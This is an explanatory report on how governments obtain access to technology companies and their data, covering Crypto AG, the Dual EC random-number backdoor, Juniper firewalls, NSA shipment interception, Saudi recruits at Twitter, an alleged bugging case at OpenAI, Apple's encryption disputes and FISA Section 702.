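Switzerland's foreign intelligence service discovered in the autumn of 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto and that the company exported weak machines, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees the country's intelligence services. The service let the exports continue and collected technical details so that it could break the machines itself, which it later did with American consent.

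GPDel concluded that this consent made the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what Crypto did. It considered the cooperation legal, but thought the foreign intelligence service was wrong not to tell any defence minister before the one in office in 2019. In 1994 and 1995 the federal police had questioned Buehler and twenty other people connected with the company, and closed their inquiry without learning who owned the company, although the foreign intelligence service already knew.

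The delegation also examined a copy of the CIA history and had no doubt it was authentic, though it found errors in the passages on Switzerland. It believed Crypto had never supplied weak machines to the Swiss government, partly because Swiss officials could inspect the designs. The delegation therefore called it irresponsible for the government to buy encryption from foreign suppliers.

Buying from a domestic supplier does not solve the problem by itself. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) describes a second Swiss manufacturer, identified by the Swiss broadcaster SRF as Omnisec, that sold insecure devices to federal agencies and two large companies. According to the article, the signals intelligence agencies of Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France also exchanged Crypto's weakened algorithms among themselves, so the machines' buyers were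 exposed to more services than the two that owned the company.

### A generator with a hidden relation

Encryption keys are made from random numbers, so anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. Computers usually start from a small amount of true randomness and stretch it with an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator. Dual EC was one such algorithm, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, included it in a standard in June 2006.

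Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have defined a way to multiply such a point by a whole number, which gives another point on the curve. The multiplication is easy, but working backwards from the two points to the number is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number, its state, and repeats three steps:

1. It multiplies P by the state and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as a new number, r.
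2. It multiplies Q by r, drops the first 16 bits of the horizontal coordinate, and outputs the rest.
3. It multiplies P by r, and the horizontal coordinate becomes the next state.

The output therefore comes from r × Q, and the next state from r × P. Someone who knows a number e for which e × Q = P can reconstruct the point r × Q from the output and multiply it by e to get r × P. That gives them the next state and so every later output. The missing 16 bits leave 65,536 possibilities, but about half are not on the curve, and a little more output is enough to identify the right one among the rest.

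Such a number e always exists. Nobody could calculate it from P and Q alone, but a designer who made Q by multiplying P by a secret number could work it out easily. Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, explained this at a cryptography conference in August 2007. *On the Possibility of a Back Door* reported tests of the attack with a Q they had made themselves, and 32 bytes of output were enough for it to work every time. An eavesdropper can often get that much, because two computers setting up a secure connection send some random numbers unencrypted.

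Shumow and Ferguson said that nobody had explained where Q came from, but that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. They suggested dropping more bits or generating a new random Q for each use. That November, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm.

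NIST had asked about Q three years earlier. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an October 2004 email exchange in which John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a workshop, where the point came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone who knows that private key can use the back door. Johnson added that Q could have come from an open procedure instead, but "NSA kyboshed this idea" and had forbidden him to discuss it publicly. The NSA, which both protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, later said that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

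### The payment to RSA

In September 2013 the New York Times reported that NSA memos in Snowden's collection appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. Bernstein and colleagues point out that dozens of commercial software libraries included Dual EC, and that it was the default in BSAFE, a widely used toolkit from the American company RSA Security. Most cryptographers had thought nobody used Dual EC, which was thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

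That December, Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported that RSA had made Dual EC the default under a $10 million contract, citing two sources familiar with it. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. Several current and former employees told Menn that government officials had misled the company by presenting the algorithm as an advance in security.

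RSA (2013) replied that it had chosen Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had "a trusted role" in strengthening encryption, and that customers could always choose another generator. It said it had relied on NIST's judgment after the 2007 warning. It "categorically" denied having a secret contract to include a "known flawed" generator, or any contract intended to weaken its products. It did not directly deny taking money to make Dual EC the default. The denial and the report can both be accurate if RSA took the money without knowing about the flaw. That explanation is more plausible for 2004 than for the six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

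NIST advised against using Dual EC in September 2013. *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1* (2014) removed it, and Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) announced the final revision, attributing the removal to public concern about the generator's security. Nobody has published the number e that relates NIST's two points, so there is no direct proof that the NSA kept it. But any innocent explanation has to account for why the NSA generated the points in secret and discouraged the open alternative.

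### Juniper's replaced constant

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software of its NetScreen firewalls. Companies used them to keep intruders out and to encrypt traffic between their offices. One change let anyone who knew a certain password log in as an administrator, and another affected Dual EC.

Juniper had used Dual EC since 2008, but with its own Q, and it fed the output through a second generator that should have hidden it. A programming error kept the second generator from running, so the devices sent out raw Dual EC output. In 2012 someone replaced Juniper's Q with a different one. The intruder presumably knew the matching e and could decrypt the traffic of customers who installed the update. Researchers led by Stephen Checkoway later showed that the method worked by putting their own Q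 into a Juniper device and decrypting its connections.

Juniper told members of Congress in 2020 that a national government was responsible, but did not name it. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in the investigation blamed Chinese state hackers. If they are right, a foreign adversary was able to spy on an American company's customers by changing only one constant in a design that the NSA had promoted.

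### Shipments opened in transit

Intercepting deliveries lets a service choose its victims more precisely. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a June 2010 report in which an NSA manager described how staff intercepted servers and routers being shipped to the agency's targets. They diverted the parcels to a secret location, installed implants that would contact the NSA once the devices were connected, then repacked the devices and sent them on. Photographs showed staff opening a Cisco box. The manager called these operations among the most productive of the NSA's hacking unit, because they set up access to networks that were otherwise hard to enter.

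The manager's example was equipment for Syria's state telecommunications company. No allied customer appears in the published pages, so the suspicion that someone tampered with Belgacom's Cisco routers before delivery remains unproven.

Cisco, an American company, said it did not work with any government to weaken its products. Its chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama that "we simply cannot operate this way" and asked for rules on what the agencies could do. In 2015 Cisco's security chief, John Stewart, said the company shipped equipment for some sensitive customers to addresses unconnected to them, so that an interceptor would not know which parcel to open. He admitted that no precaution was certain to work. Decoy addresses also do not help if the service learns the real destination from the company's order records, or if the weakness is already in the product.

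### Chips and cloud hosts

AI developers depend most obviously on the makers of accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. These chips run firmware, low-level software that the manufacturer writes and customers can seldom fully inspect. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading American maker, over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on the company's blog in August that its chips have no back doors or kill switches and should not have them. The regulator had published no proof, and a government promoting its own chip industry has reasons to make this accusation.

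Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of servers containing advanced chips, to catch buyers who diverted them to China in violation of export controls. A tracker is much less intrusive than an implant that opens a network, but an official who can hide a tracker inside a server has the physical access needed to install an implant.

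For a developer outside the United States, the supplier answers to a foreign government. Mistral announced in June 2025 that it would build a computing platform in France with 18,000 Nvidia processors. Like Crypto AG's customers, it cannot easily verify equipment from abroad, although there is no evidence that any government has rigged Nvidia's products.

Many developers also rent their computers. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's chips, and described Amazon as its main training partner and cloud provider. A cloud host maintains the machines and controls the software that its customer's software runs on. Encryption alone does not hide model weights from the host, because the chips need them in readable form to run the model. Some newer chips can shield data from the host while they process it, but the developer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer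 instead.

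## Saudi recruits at Twitter and the 2026 recording case at OpenAI

An intelligence service can recruit a company's employees instead of breaking in or tampering with its equipment. Saudi officials did this at Twitter in 2014 and 2015, and an American jury later found that one of the employees had acted as an agent of a foreign government. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI for allegedly hiding a recorder in a conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and nobody has established that the Saudi government directed him.

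### Two Twitter employees and a Saudi official

Ahmad Abouammo worked at Twitter from 2013 to 2015 as its media partnerships manager for the Middle East and North Africa. He helped prominent people and news organisations in the region use the platform, so his job involved dealing with Saudi officials. One of them was Bader al-Asaker, who ran the private office of Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince.

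Al-Asaker gave Abouammo a luxury watch when the two men met in London in December 2014. According to prosecutors, Abouammo began looking up private account details within about a week of returning to San Francisco. One of the accounts was @mujtahidd, whose anonymous author had more than a million followers and accused the royal family of corruption. Twitter held the email address and phone number behind the account.

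The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* reports that Abouammo received two wire transfers of $100,000 each and a watch, which he valued at $42,000 when he tried to sell it online, for information about two dissidents. The money went to a Lebanese bank account in his father's name, and he brought some of it to the United States in small transfers with false descriptions. The second $100,000 arrived after he had left Twitter, with a note apologising for the delay.

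Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was an engineer who kept Twitter's systems running. Ahmed Almutairi, whose marketing company worked for the royal family, put him in touch with al-Asaker. In May 2015 Alzabarah flew to Washington to meet the official, and about a week later he started looking up users. By mid-November he had opened the data of more than 6,000 accounts, though his job gave him no reason to. The data included email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses, which can show roughly where a person is.

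Saudi police had already sent Twitter emergency requests for information about at least 33 of those accounts. Saudi Arabia could not compel an American company to answer, but an employee with access to the data could provide it without the company's approval.

Alzabarah's reward is less clear than Abouammo's. The 2019 criminal complaint describes notes in which he hoped for a permanent job with an organisation connected to al-Asaker, and prosecutors said he worked there after leaving Twitter.

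### How Twitter found out

The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter in late 2015 that the Saudis were grooming Alzabarah. If so, the company's own monitoring had missed about six months of look-ups. Managers confronted him on 2 December 2015. He admitted opening the data but said he had done it out of curiosity. They put him on leave and had him escorted from the building. The next day he flew to Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter, and he resigned by email on the way.

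Later that month Twitter warned a few dozen users that state-sponsored attackers might have sought their information. In 2018 Saudi authorities arrested Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker who ran an anonymous satirical account, and a court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. His sister blames the Twitter recruits, but no public evidence shows how the authorities identified him.

Twitter does not seem to have noticed Abouammo's look-ups while he worked there. Two FBI agents visited him at his home in Seattle in October 2018. He told them that al-Asaker had paid him for consulting, and when they asked for documents he made a fake invoice and emailed it to one of them.

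In 2022 Peiter Zatko, a former head of security at Twitter, alleged that about half the staff still had access to sensitive systems. He also said that the government of India, another American security partner, had forced the company to hire at least one government agent. Twitter called his account inaccurate, and no court has tested the claim about India.

### Abouammo's conviction and appeals

In November 2019 prosecutors charged Abouammo, Alzabarah and Almutairi with acting as unregistered Saudi agents, as Zerkalo.az's *Бывших сотрудников Twitter обвинили в шпионаже в пользу Саудовской Аравии* reported. The charge comes from section 951 of the federal criminal code, which applies to anyone who agrees to operate in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government or official without notifying the attorney general. The information involved need not be secret or commercially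 valuable, which suited a case about phone numbers and email addresses.

Only Abouammo stood trial. Alzabarah and Almutairi were in Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors never charged al-Asaker. Abouammo's lawyers argued that he had merely done his job and accepted gifts for it. They said the government had let the more important suspect, Alzabarah, leave the country while the FBI was watching him.

In August 2022 the jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as a foreign agent, money laundering and falsifying a record, and acquitted him on five fraud counts. Prosecutors asked for a little over seven years in prison. The judge sentenced him to three and a half and ordered him to forfeit $242,000.

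An appeals court upheld Abouammo's convictions in December 2024, and he left prison in June 2025. On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction for falsifying a record, because he had made the invoice in Seattle and prosecutors had tried him in San Francisco. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that such a trial "must take place where the defendant falsified the document". The Court had held in 2023 that prosecutors may retry a defendant after a trial in the wrong place. The ruling did not affect his other convictions, including the one for acting as a foreign agent.

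### A recorder behind a television

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder in an executive conference room at one of the company's San Francisco buildings. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of the room's television. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. Prosecutors said discussions in the room covered research, product plans, technical progress and commercial partnerships.

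OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been in the conference room for about two days. It suspected Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarises the criminal complaint. The room had no camera when someone installed the recorder, but cameras elsewhere had filmed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September. He was not authorised to enter the room or attend meetings there.

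OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and on 5 October the camera filmed him entering and looking behind the television. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, he left a bag unattended in another room that day. Security staff opened it and found his identity card, his wallet and a similar recorder.

The complaint also relies on questions that investigators found in two programs. Alfozan allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and where leaders met outside partners. A chatbot account associated with his wife had received requests for help building, testing and disguising a continuous recorder. Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026) quotes the Justice Department as saying that some of those requests mentioned the unique hardware address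 of the recorder behind the television. That is the most specific link between the account and the device, though prosecutors would still have to show who typed the requests.

The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. The company said it had used its own models to work out where the recorder came from and who had planted it. It also said it had evidence that he planned to put recorders in other parts of the building. It said it had no indications "at this time" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

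That statement is reassuring about the most valuable files, but it dates from 13 October, before prosecutors described what they found on his computer. It also does not cover what people said in the room, which could include algorithmic secrets.

### The detention memo

Senior officials described the case as a matter of national security from the start. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, called it an "alleged attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications", and officials have since named it among threats to American AI. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a narrower charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The complaint did not state what Alfozan meant to do with the recordings.

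Prosecutors described his Saudi contacts in a memo arguing that he should stay in jail until trial. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports the main allegations:

- Throughout 2025 and 2026, he often exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, most recently on 5 October. This person told him that Saudi Arabia was launching an AI initiative and wanted him to join it.
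- In May 2026 the same person wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. Asked when he would leave OpenAI, he said he would wait until his stock vested.
- He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, at the start of his parental leave. A note called "Riyadh tasks" listed finding an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son.
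- After his arrest, a Saudi military official booked and paid for his family's flight out of the country.

CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office was in contact with* (2026) adds that his wife and infant son travelled in business class.

Prosecutors wrote the memo to persuade a judge that Alfozan might flee, and it is good evidence for that. He had a ticket and a plan to move, and someone in the Saudi military was willing to help his family. The memo is much weaker evidence of spying. The published messages include an invitation to take a job in Saudi Arabia but no request to record anything or collect information. He also wanted to wait for his stock, which suggests that he was thinking about an ordinary change of employer.

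The flight is harder to attribute to recruitment, because the military official might have been a relative, a friend or someone acting on orders, and public accounts do not establish which. On 19 October the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear for trial and kept him in jail.

### The recordings and the bond

By November, Vince Chhabria, the district judge who will try the case, had expressed concern about keeping him in custody unless the government disclosed evidence to support a more serious charge. Prosecutors then told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work as a foreign agent on his part, according to *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, an AFP report in The Times of Israel that draws on the New York Times.

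A few days later, on 23 November, they filed a more damaging description of his computer. According to *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, investigators had found hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September. Someone had sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and used AI to transcribe some of them. Alfozan also appeared to have uploaded some recordings to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company.

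The device behind the television does not seem to have made all these recordings. OpenAI thought the device had been there only since about 28 September, but the recordings covered the whole month. Alfozan might have used the second recorder, an ordinary phone or an earlier hiding place.

Whether Alfozan took part in the recorded conversations matters to the charge, because federal law generally lets people record their own conversations without telling anyone else. Recordings of his own meetings might be legal under the federal statute, although California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. Recordings from the executive room would be different, because he had no right to attend meetings there.

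At the hearing on 24 November the prosecutor, Nick Parker, said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices and "trade-secret material" on his computer. This may be consistent with the government's earlier statement. Theft of trade secrets depends on intent, and having the material does not establish what he meant to do with it. Investigators may also have listened to more of the files in the meantime.

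Tse released him the same day, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Alfozan had to put up $500,000 of a $1 million bond, and three old friends guaranteed the rest. He must wear a GPS ankle monitor, keep a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California. Infobae's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) reports that he may not contact OpenAI employees and may see only the company information authorised for his defence.

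KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors soon asked a judge to send him back to jail because of his extensive ties to Saudi Arabia. On 3 December, Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported his lawyer's reply that he was complying fully with his release conditions and would not flee. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

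### The defence

Alfozan faces one count, with a maximum sentence of five years. In October, his first lawyer argued that prosecutors had charged him under a recording statute, not as a foreign agent or a thief of trade secrets, and that his national origin was not evidence (Combs 2026, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*). His later lawyer, David Rizk, said that most or all of the government's concerns would "prove illusory". In a filing on 20 November, the defence wrote that Alfozan had "no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had given investigators access to his phone.

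His career supports part of this. Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI employee caught planting a recording device* traces it from a computer science degree at MIT through five years at Meta and a start-up. In 2023 he became a venture partner at Raed Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh. The Los Angeles Times reports that he had said he hoped to work eventually in the technology industry at home. Someone with that background would probably know influential Saudis, and a Saudi planning an AI project would have good reasons to want him.

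None of this explains the recorder. His lawyers do not appear to have explained it publicly, and they do not have to, because the prosecution must prove its case. But strong evidence about the device does not show whom the recordings were for. He could have wanted them for a start-up or a future employer, to trade on, or for reasons unrelated to money. He could also have wanted them for Saudi intelligence, though prosecutors have not charged that.

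Judge Chhabria, who also presided over the trial of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, has already insisted on proof of a link with a government. Ding was convicted, but ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026) reports that in August Chhabria threw out the economic espionage counts because the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria let the trade-secret convictions stand. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". To charge Alfozan with economic espionage, prosecutors would probably need better evidence of a government's involvement than the messages they have described.

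The Saudi government does not appear to have commented publicly on the case by early December 2026.

### Saudi Arabia and American AI developers

Saudi Arabia is a longtime security partner of the United States, though relations have sometimes been strained. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018, American intelligence assessed that the crown prince had approved the operation, which he denies. During his visit to the White House in November 2025, the two governments signed a defence agreement and a memorandum on AI, and President Trump named the kingdom a major non-NATO ally. That status makes arms sales and military cooperation easier but does not oblige the United States to defend the country.

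The crown prince had launched a state AI company, Humain, in May 2025. It belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the sovereign wealth fund he chairs. Humain builds data centres, develops Arabic-language models and invests in foreign technology firms. It depends on American chips, and in November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

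Elon Musk's xAI has the closest ties to Humain of any American developer. In November 2025 the two companies announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia, and in February 2026 Humain said it had invested $3 billion in xAI. Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022 and renamed X, belongs to the same group. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a Saudi investor who had held shares in Twitter since 2011, kept his stake when Musk took over.

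OpenAI's Saudi links are looser. Humain offered OpenAI's open-weight models in Saudi Arabia in August 2025, but anyone may host them. Press reports that year said OpenAI had discussed raising money from the Public Investment Fund. Anthropic has been warier, reportedly ruling out Saudi buyers for a block of its shares in 2024 on national security grounds, though it later accepted money from Qatar's sovereign fund.

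These ties make some of the evidence against Alfozan look more ordinary. Saudi Arabia was openly building an AI industry and hiring for it, so a royal who urged a Saudi engineer at OpenAI to come home was doing what many officials and executives would have done. The same ties also give Saudi officials, who negotiate with several American developers, a commercial reason to want to know what one developer had offered another partner or how far its unreleased models had progressed. But the published accounts do not link the photographed term sheet to a Saudi deal or to any recipient in Saudi Arabia.

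### Comparing the cases

| | Twitter | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Abouammo's job gave him contact with Saudi officials and tools for looking up users; Alzabarah used an engineer's access without a work reason | Alfozan worked in the building but had no right to enter the room |
| Information | Contact details and internet addresses of dissidents and other users | Allegedly, conversations about technology and partnerships, and a photographed term sheet |
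| Recruitment | A Saudi official met both men; Abouammo received a watch and $200,000 | Prosecutors describe job offers from a royal, but no payment or instruction to collect information |
| Detection | Reportedly a tip from Western intelligence about Alzabarah; an FBI inquiry for Abouammo | Staff found the recorder, and cameras and chatbot records pointed to a suspect |
| Charge | Acting as a Saudi agent, fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record | One count of intercepting oral communications |
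| Status | Abouammo served a prison sentence; Alzabarah has not stood trial | Not guilty plea; trial due in January 2027 |

In the Twitter case, prosecutors could show that a Saudi official met an employee and gave him a present, that the employee looked up the official's critics, and that money followed. Each step alone could have had an innocent explanation, and Abouammo's lawyers offered several, but the jury could compare the dates of the look-ups and the payments. The public evidence against Alfozan includes no such sequence. Prosecutors point out that he was in touch with Saudis while he was allegedly recording, but he had been in touch with them throughout 2025 and 2026. Evidence of a payment, a request for particular information or a recording sent to Riyadh would make the cases much more similar.

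The companies also handled their suspects differently. Twitter confronted Alzabarah and sent him home, and he was out of the country within about a day. OpenAI watched Alfozan for several days after finding the recorder, while he apparently still believed it was hidden. The delay gave the FBI the footage of 5 October and time to arrest him before his flight. Alzabarah's escape may explain why prosecutors have fought so hard over Alfozan's bond, but it is not evidence about Alfozan's intentions, and a judge has to decide the question on Alfozan's own conduct.

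The recorder at OpenAI was found partly by luck, because someone happened to look where it was. If the prosecutors are right about the September recordings, Alfozan had already been recording for weeks by then. Twitter, by contrast, had records of which accounts an employee opened, but for months nobody acted on them. The records later helped investigators reconstruct the look-ups.

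## Legal orders for data and weakened encryption: Apple and Section 702

Unlike Saudi Arabia in the Twitter case, a government with jurisdiction over a company can order it to hand over data, and can often forbid it from telling anyone. The United States has this power over most frontier developers, and Britain claims it over any large service with British users.

### The FBI's order to Apple, 2016

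In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and then died in a shoot-out with the police. The FBI recovered an iPhone that Farook's employer, the county government, had given him for work. The county agreed to a search, but nobody alive knew the passcode. The phone imposed longer and longer delays after wrong guesses and might have erased its data after the tenth.

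On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to write software that would do three things:

- turn off the automatic erasure;
- let the FBI enter guesses electronically instead of typing them on the screen;
- remove the delays that the phone's software added between guesses.

The phone took about 80 milliseconds to check a guess, so a computer could then have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in under 15 minutes. The FBI could not do this without Apple because an iPhone runs only system software that carries Apple's digital signature. The order required the software to work on this phone alone and allowed Apple to keep the phone and the software on its own premises during the attempt.

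The legal basis was the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In 1977 the Supreme Court relied on it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much the order would burden it and whether the FBI needed its help.

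Apple asked Pym to cancel the order. It argued that Congress had debated such a power and never granted it, and that forcing the company to write code violated its freedom of speech. It estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks, but its main worry was that more requests would follow. The Justice Department replied that the order concerned one phone. The software would have needed a new signature to run on any other phone, but a ruling against Apple would have helped other prosecutors with locked iPhones, and the Manhattan district attorney said he had 175 of them.

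No ruling settled the question. In a Brooklyn drug case, another magistrate judge, James Orenstein, refused a similar request on 29 February, holding that the Act could not give courts a power that Congress had chosen to withhold. His opinion does not bind other courts. Pym never ruled on Apple's objections, because the government told her the day before the hearing that an outside party had shown it another way to get into the phone. A week later the government said it had opened the phone and withdrew its request. The Brooklyn case ended in April, when someone supplied the passcode.

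The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that the head of one FBI hacking unit learned of the problem only in February 2016, and that he knew a contractor who had almost finished a solution. The government's claim that only Apple could help was therefore wrong, although the officials who made it may have believed it.

### Britain's technical capability notices

Britain has given its ministers a power like the one Apple said Congress had withheld. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a communications company a technical capability notice. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains that a notice obliges the company to be able to carry out warrants and can require it to remove encryption that it has applied itself, but does not authorise surveillance.

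The home secretary must consult the company and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. The company can ask for a review and can then go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. A 2024 amendment bars the company from reducing existing access while a review continues. The company may not reveal that it has received a notice without the home secretary's permission. The Act also allows notices to companies outside the UK about conduct outside the UK.

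### Apple's encrypted backups

By default, Apple keeps a copy of the keys to a customer's iCloud backups, so it can decrypt most of them when it receives a warrant. Customers who turn on a feature called Advanced Data Protection hold the only keys, so Apple cannot decrypt their backups for anyone.

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the home secretary had secretly ordered Apple to give British authorities access to this protected data. Accounts date the notice to late 2024 or January 2025. Two weeks after the report, Apple withdrew the feature from British customers. Apple gave no reason, and The Record notes that the law would have prohibited it from citing a notice. Apple said that it had never built a back door and never would.

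Withdrawing the feature in Britain probably did not satisfy the notice. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that, according to a court filing that became public in August 2025, the notice covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world. An ally was therefore demanding that an American company provide a way into Americans' data.

The American government objected. President Trump compared the demand to Chinese practice, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, which press accounts said covered only British users. Two senior British officials told the newspaper that the Americans were no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it. If so, the objection protected Americans'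 data, but Britain kept its power to issue such orders.

Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), three tribunal judges, summarise Apple's legal challenge in a judgment of 19 November. Apple brought its first claim in early 2025. The government wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. The tribunal later dismissed the claim because of what the judges call a change of circumstances, and Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. Privacy International, the campaign group Liberty and two individuals have brought a separate claim.

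The November judgment confirmed for the first time that the home secretary has given Apple a notice. Her evidence was that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" this, and that an inquiry into press reports had found no government source. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that she produced no assessment of any damage from the April 2025 disclosures. The tribunal did not decide whether the notice is lawful or how much of its content to publish. The parties hope for a trial in the first half of 2027, and until then British customers remain without the feature.

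Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general, the vice president and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the issue further with Congress.

### How Section 702 works

Section 702 of FISA, the American surveillance law behind PRISM, works in five steps:

1. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the kinds of intelligence that agencies may seek, and write rules for choosing targets and handling their data.
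2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certifications and rules. It does not approve individual targets.
3. Analysts pick targets, who must be non-Americans whom the analysts reasonably believe to be abroad, and list their selectors.
4. The government sends the company a directive. The company can challenge it in the same court. If it complies, it receives payment for its costs and protection from lawsuits.
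5. The company hands over the targets' communications, which the agencies store and can search again later.

American officials estimated 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, up from 89,138 in 2013, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The government also collects messages that Americans send to a target, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant.

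Snowden's slides on PRISM listed nine services, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple, and described collection directly from their servers. The companies denied giving direct access. In 2014 an official oversight board supported them, explaining that the government sends selectors, such as email addresses, and the company returns the matching data. Section 702 also covers taps on the internet's main cables, with help from the companies that run them. In a 2011 opinion, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court said the government collected more than 250 million internet communications a year under the law, about 91% of them through PRISM.

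### The wider definition of a provider

Section 702 originally applied to phone, internet and email companies, cloud storage and processing services, and other "communication service providers" with access to messages. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that a company that had objected to a directive did not fit the definition, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. Press reports described the company as a data centre operator.

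Congress reversed the result in April 2024. The law now covers any service provider with access to equipment "that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications, except hotels, homes, restaurants and a few others. Read literally, it would include a landlord or a maintenance firm with a key to the server room. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for the kind of company in the court case, but Congress did not write that promise into the law.

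### The failed renewal of 2026

The 2024 law was due to expire on 20 April 2026. President Trump wanted to renew it unchanged for 18 months, while members of both parties wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reports that the House voted down both this renewal and a five-year one, and that Congress then extended the law to 30 April. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that added criminal penalties and required the FBI to justify its searches in writing, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). With the Senate unpersuaded, Congress extended the law again the next day, to 12 June.

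On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House's bill. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the House then rejected a further extension because Democrats objected to Trump's choice of acting intelligence director, and that the law lapsed.

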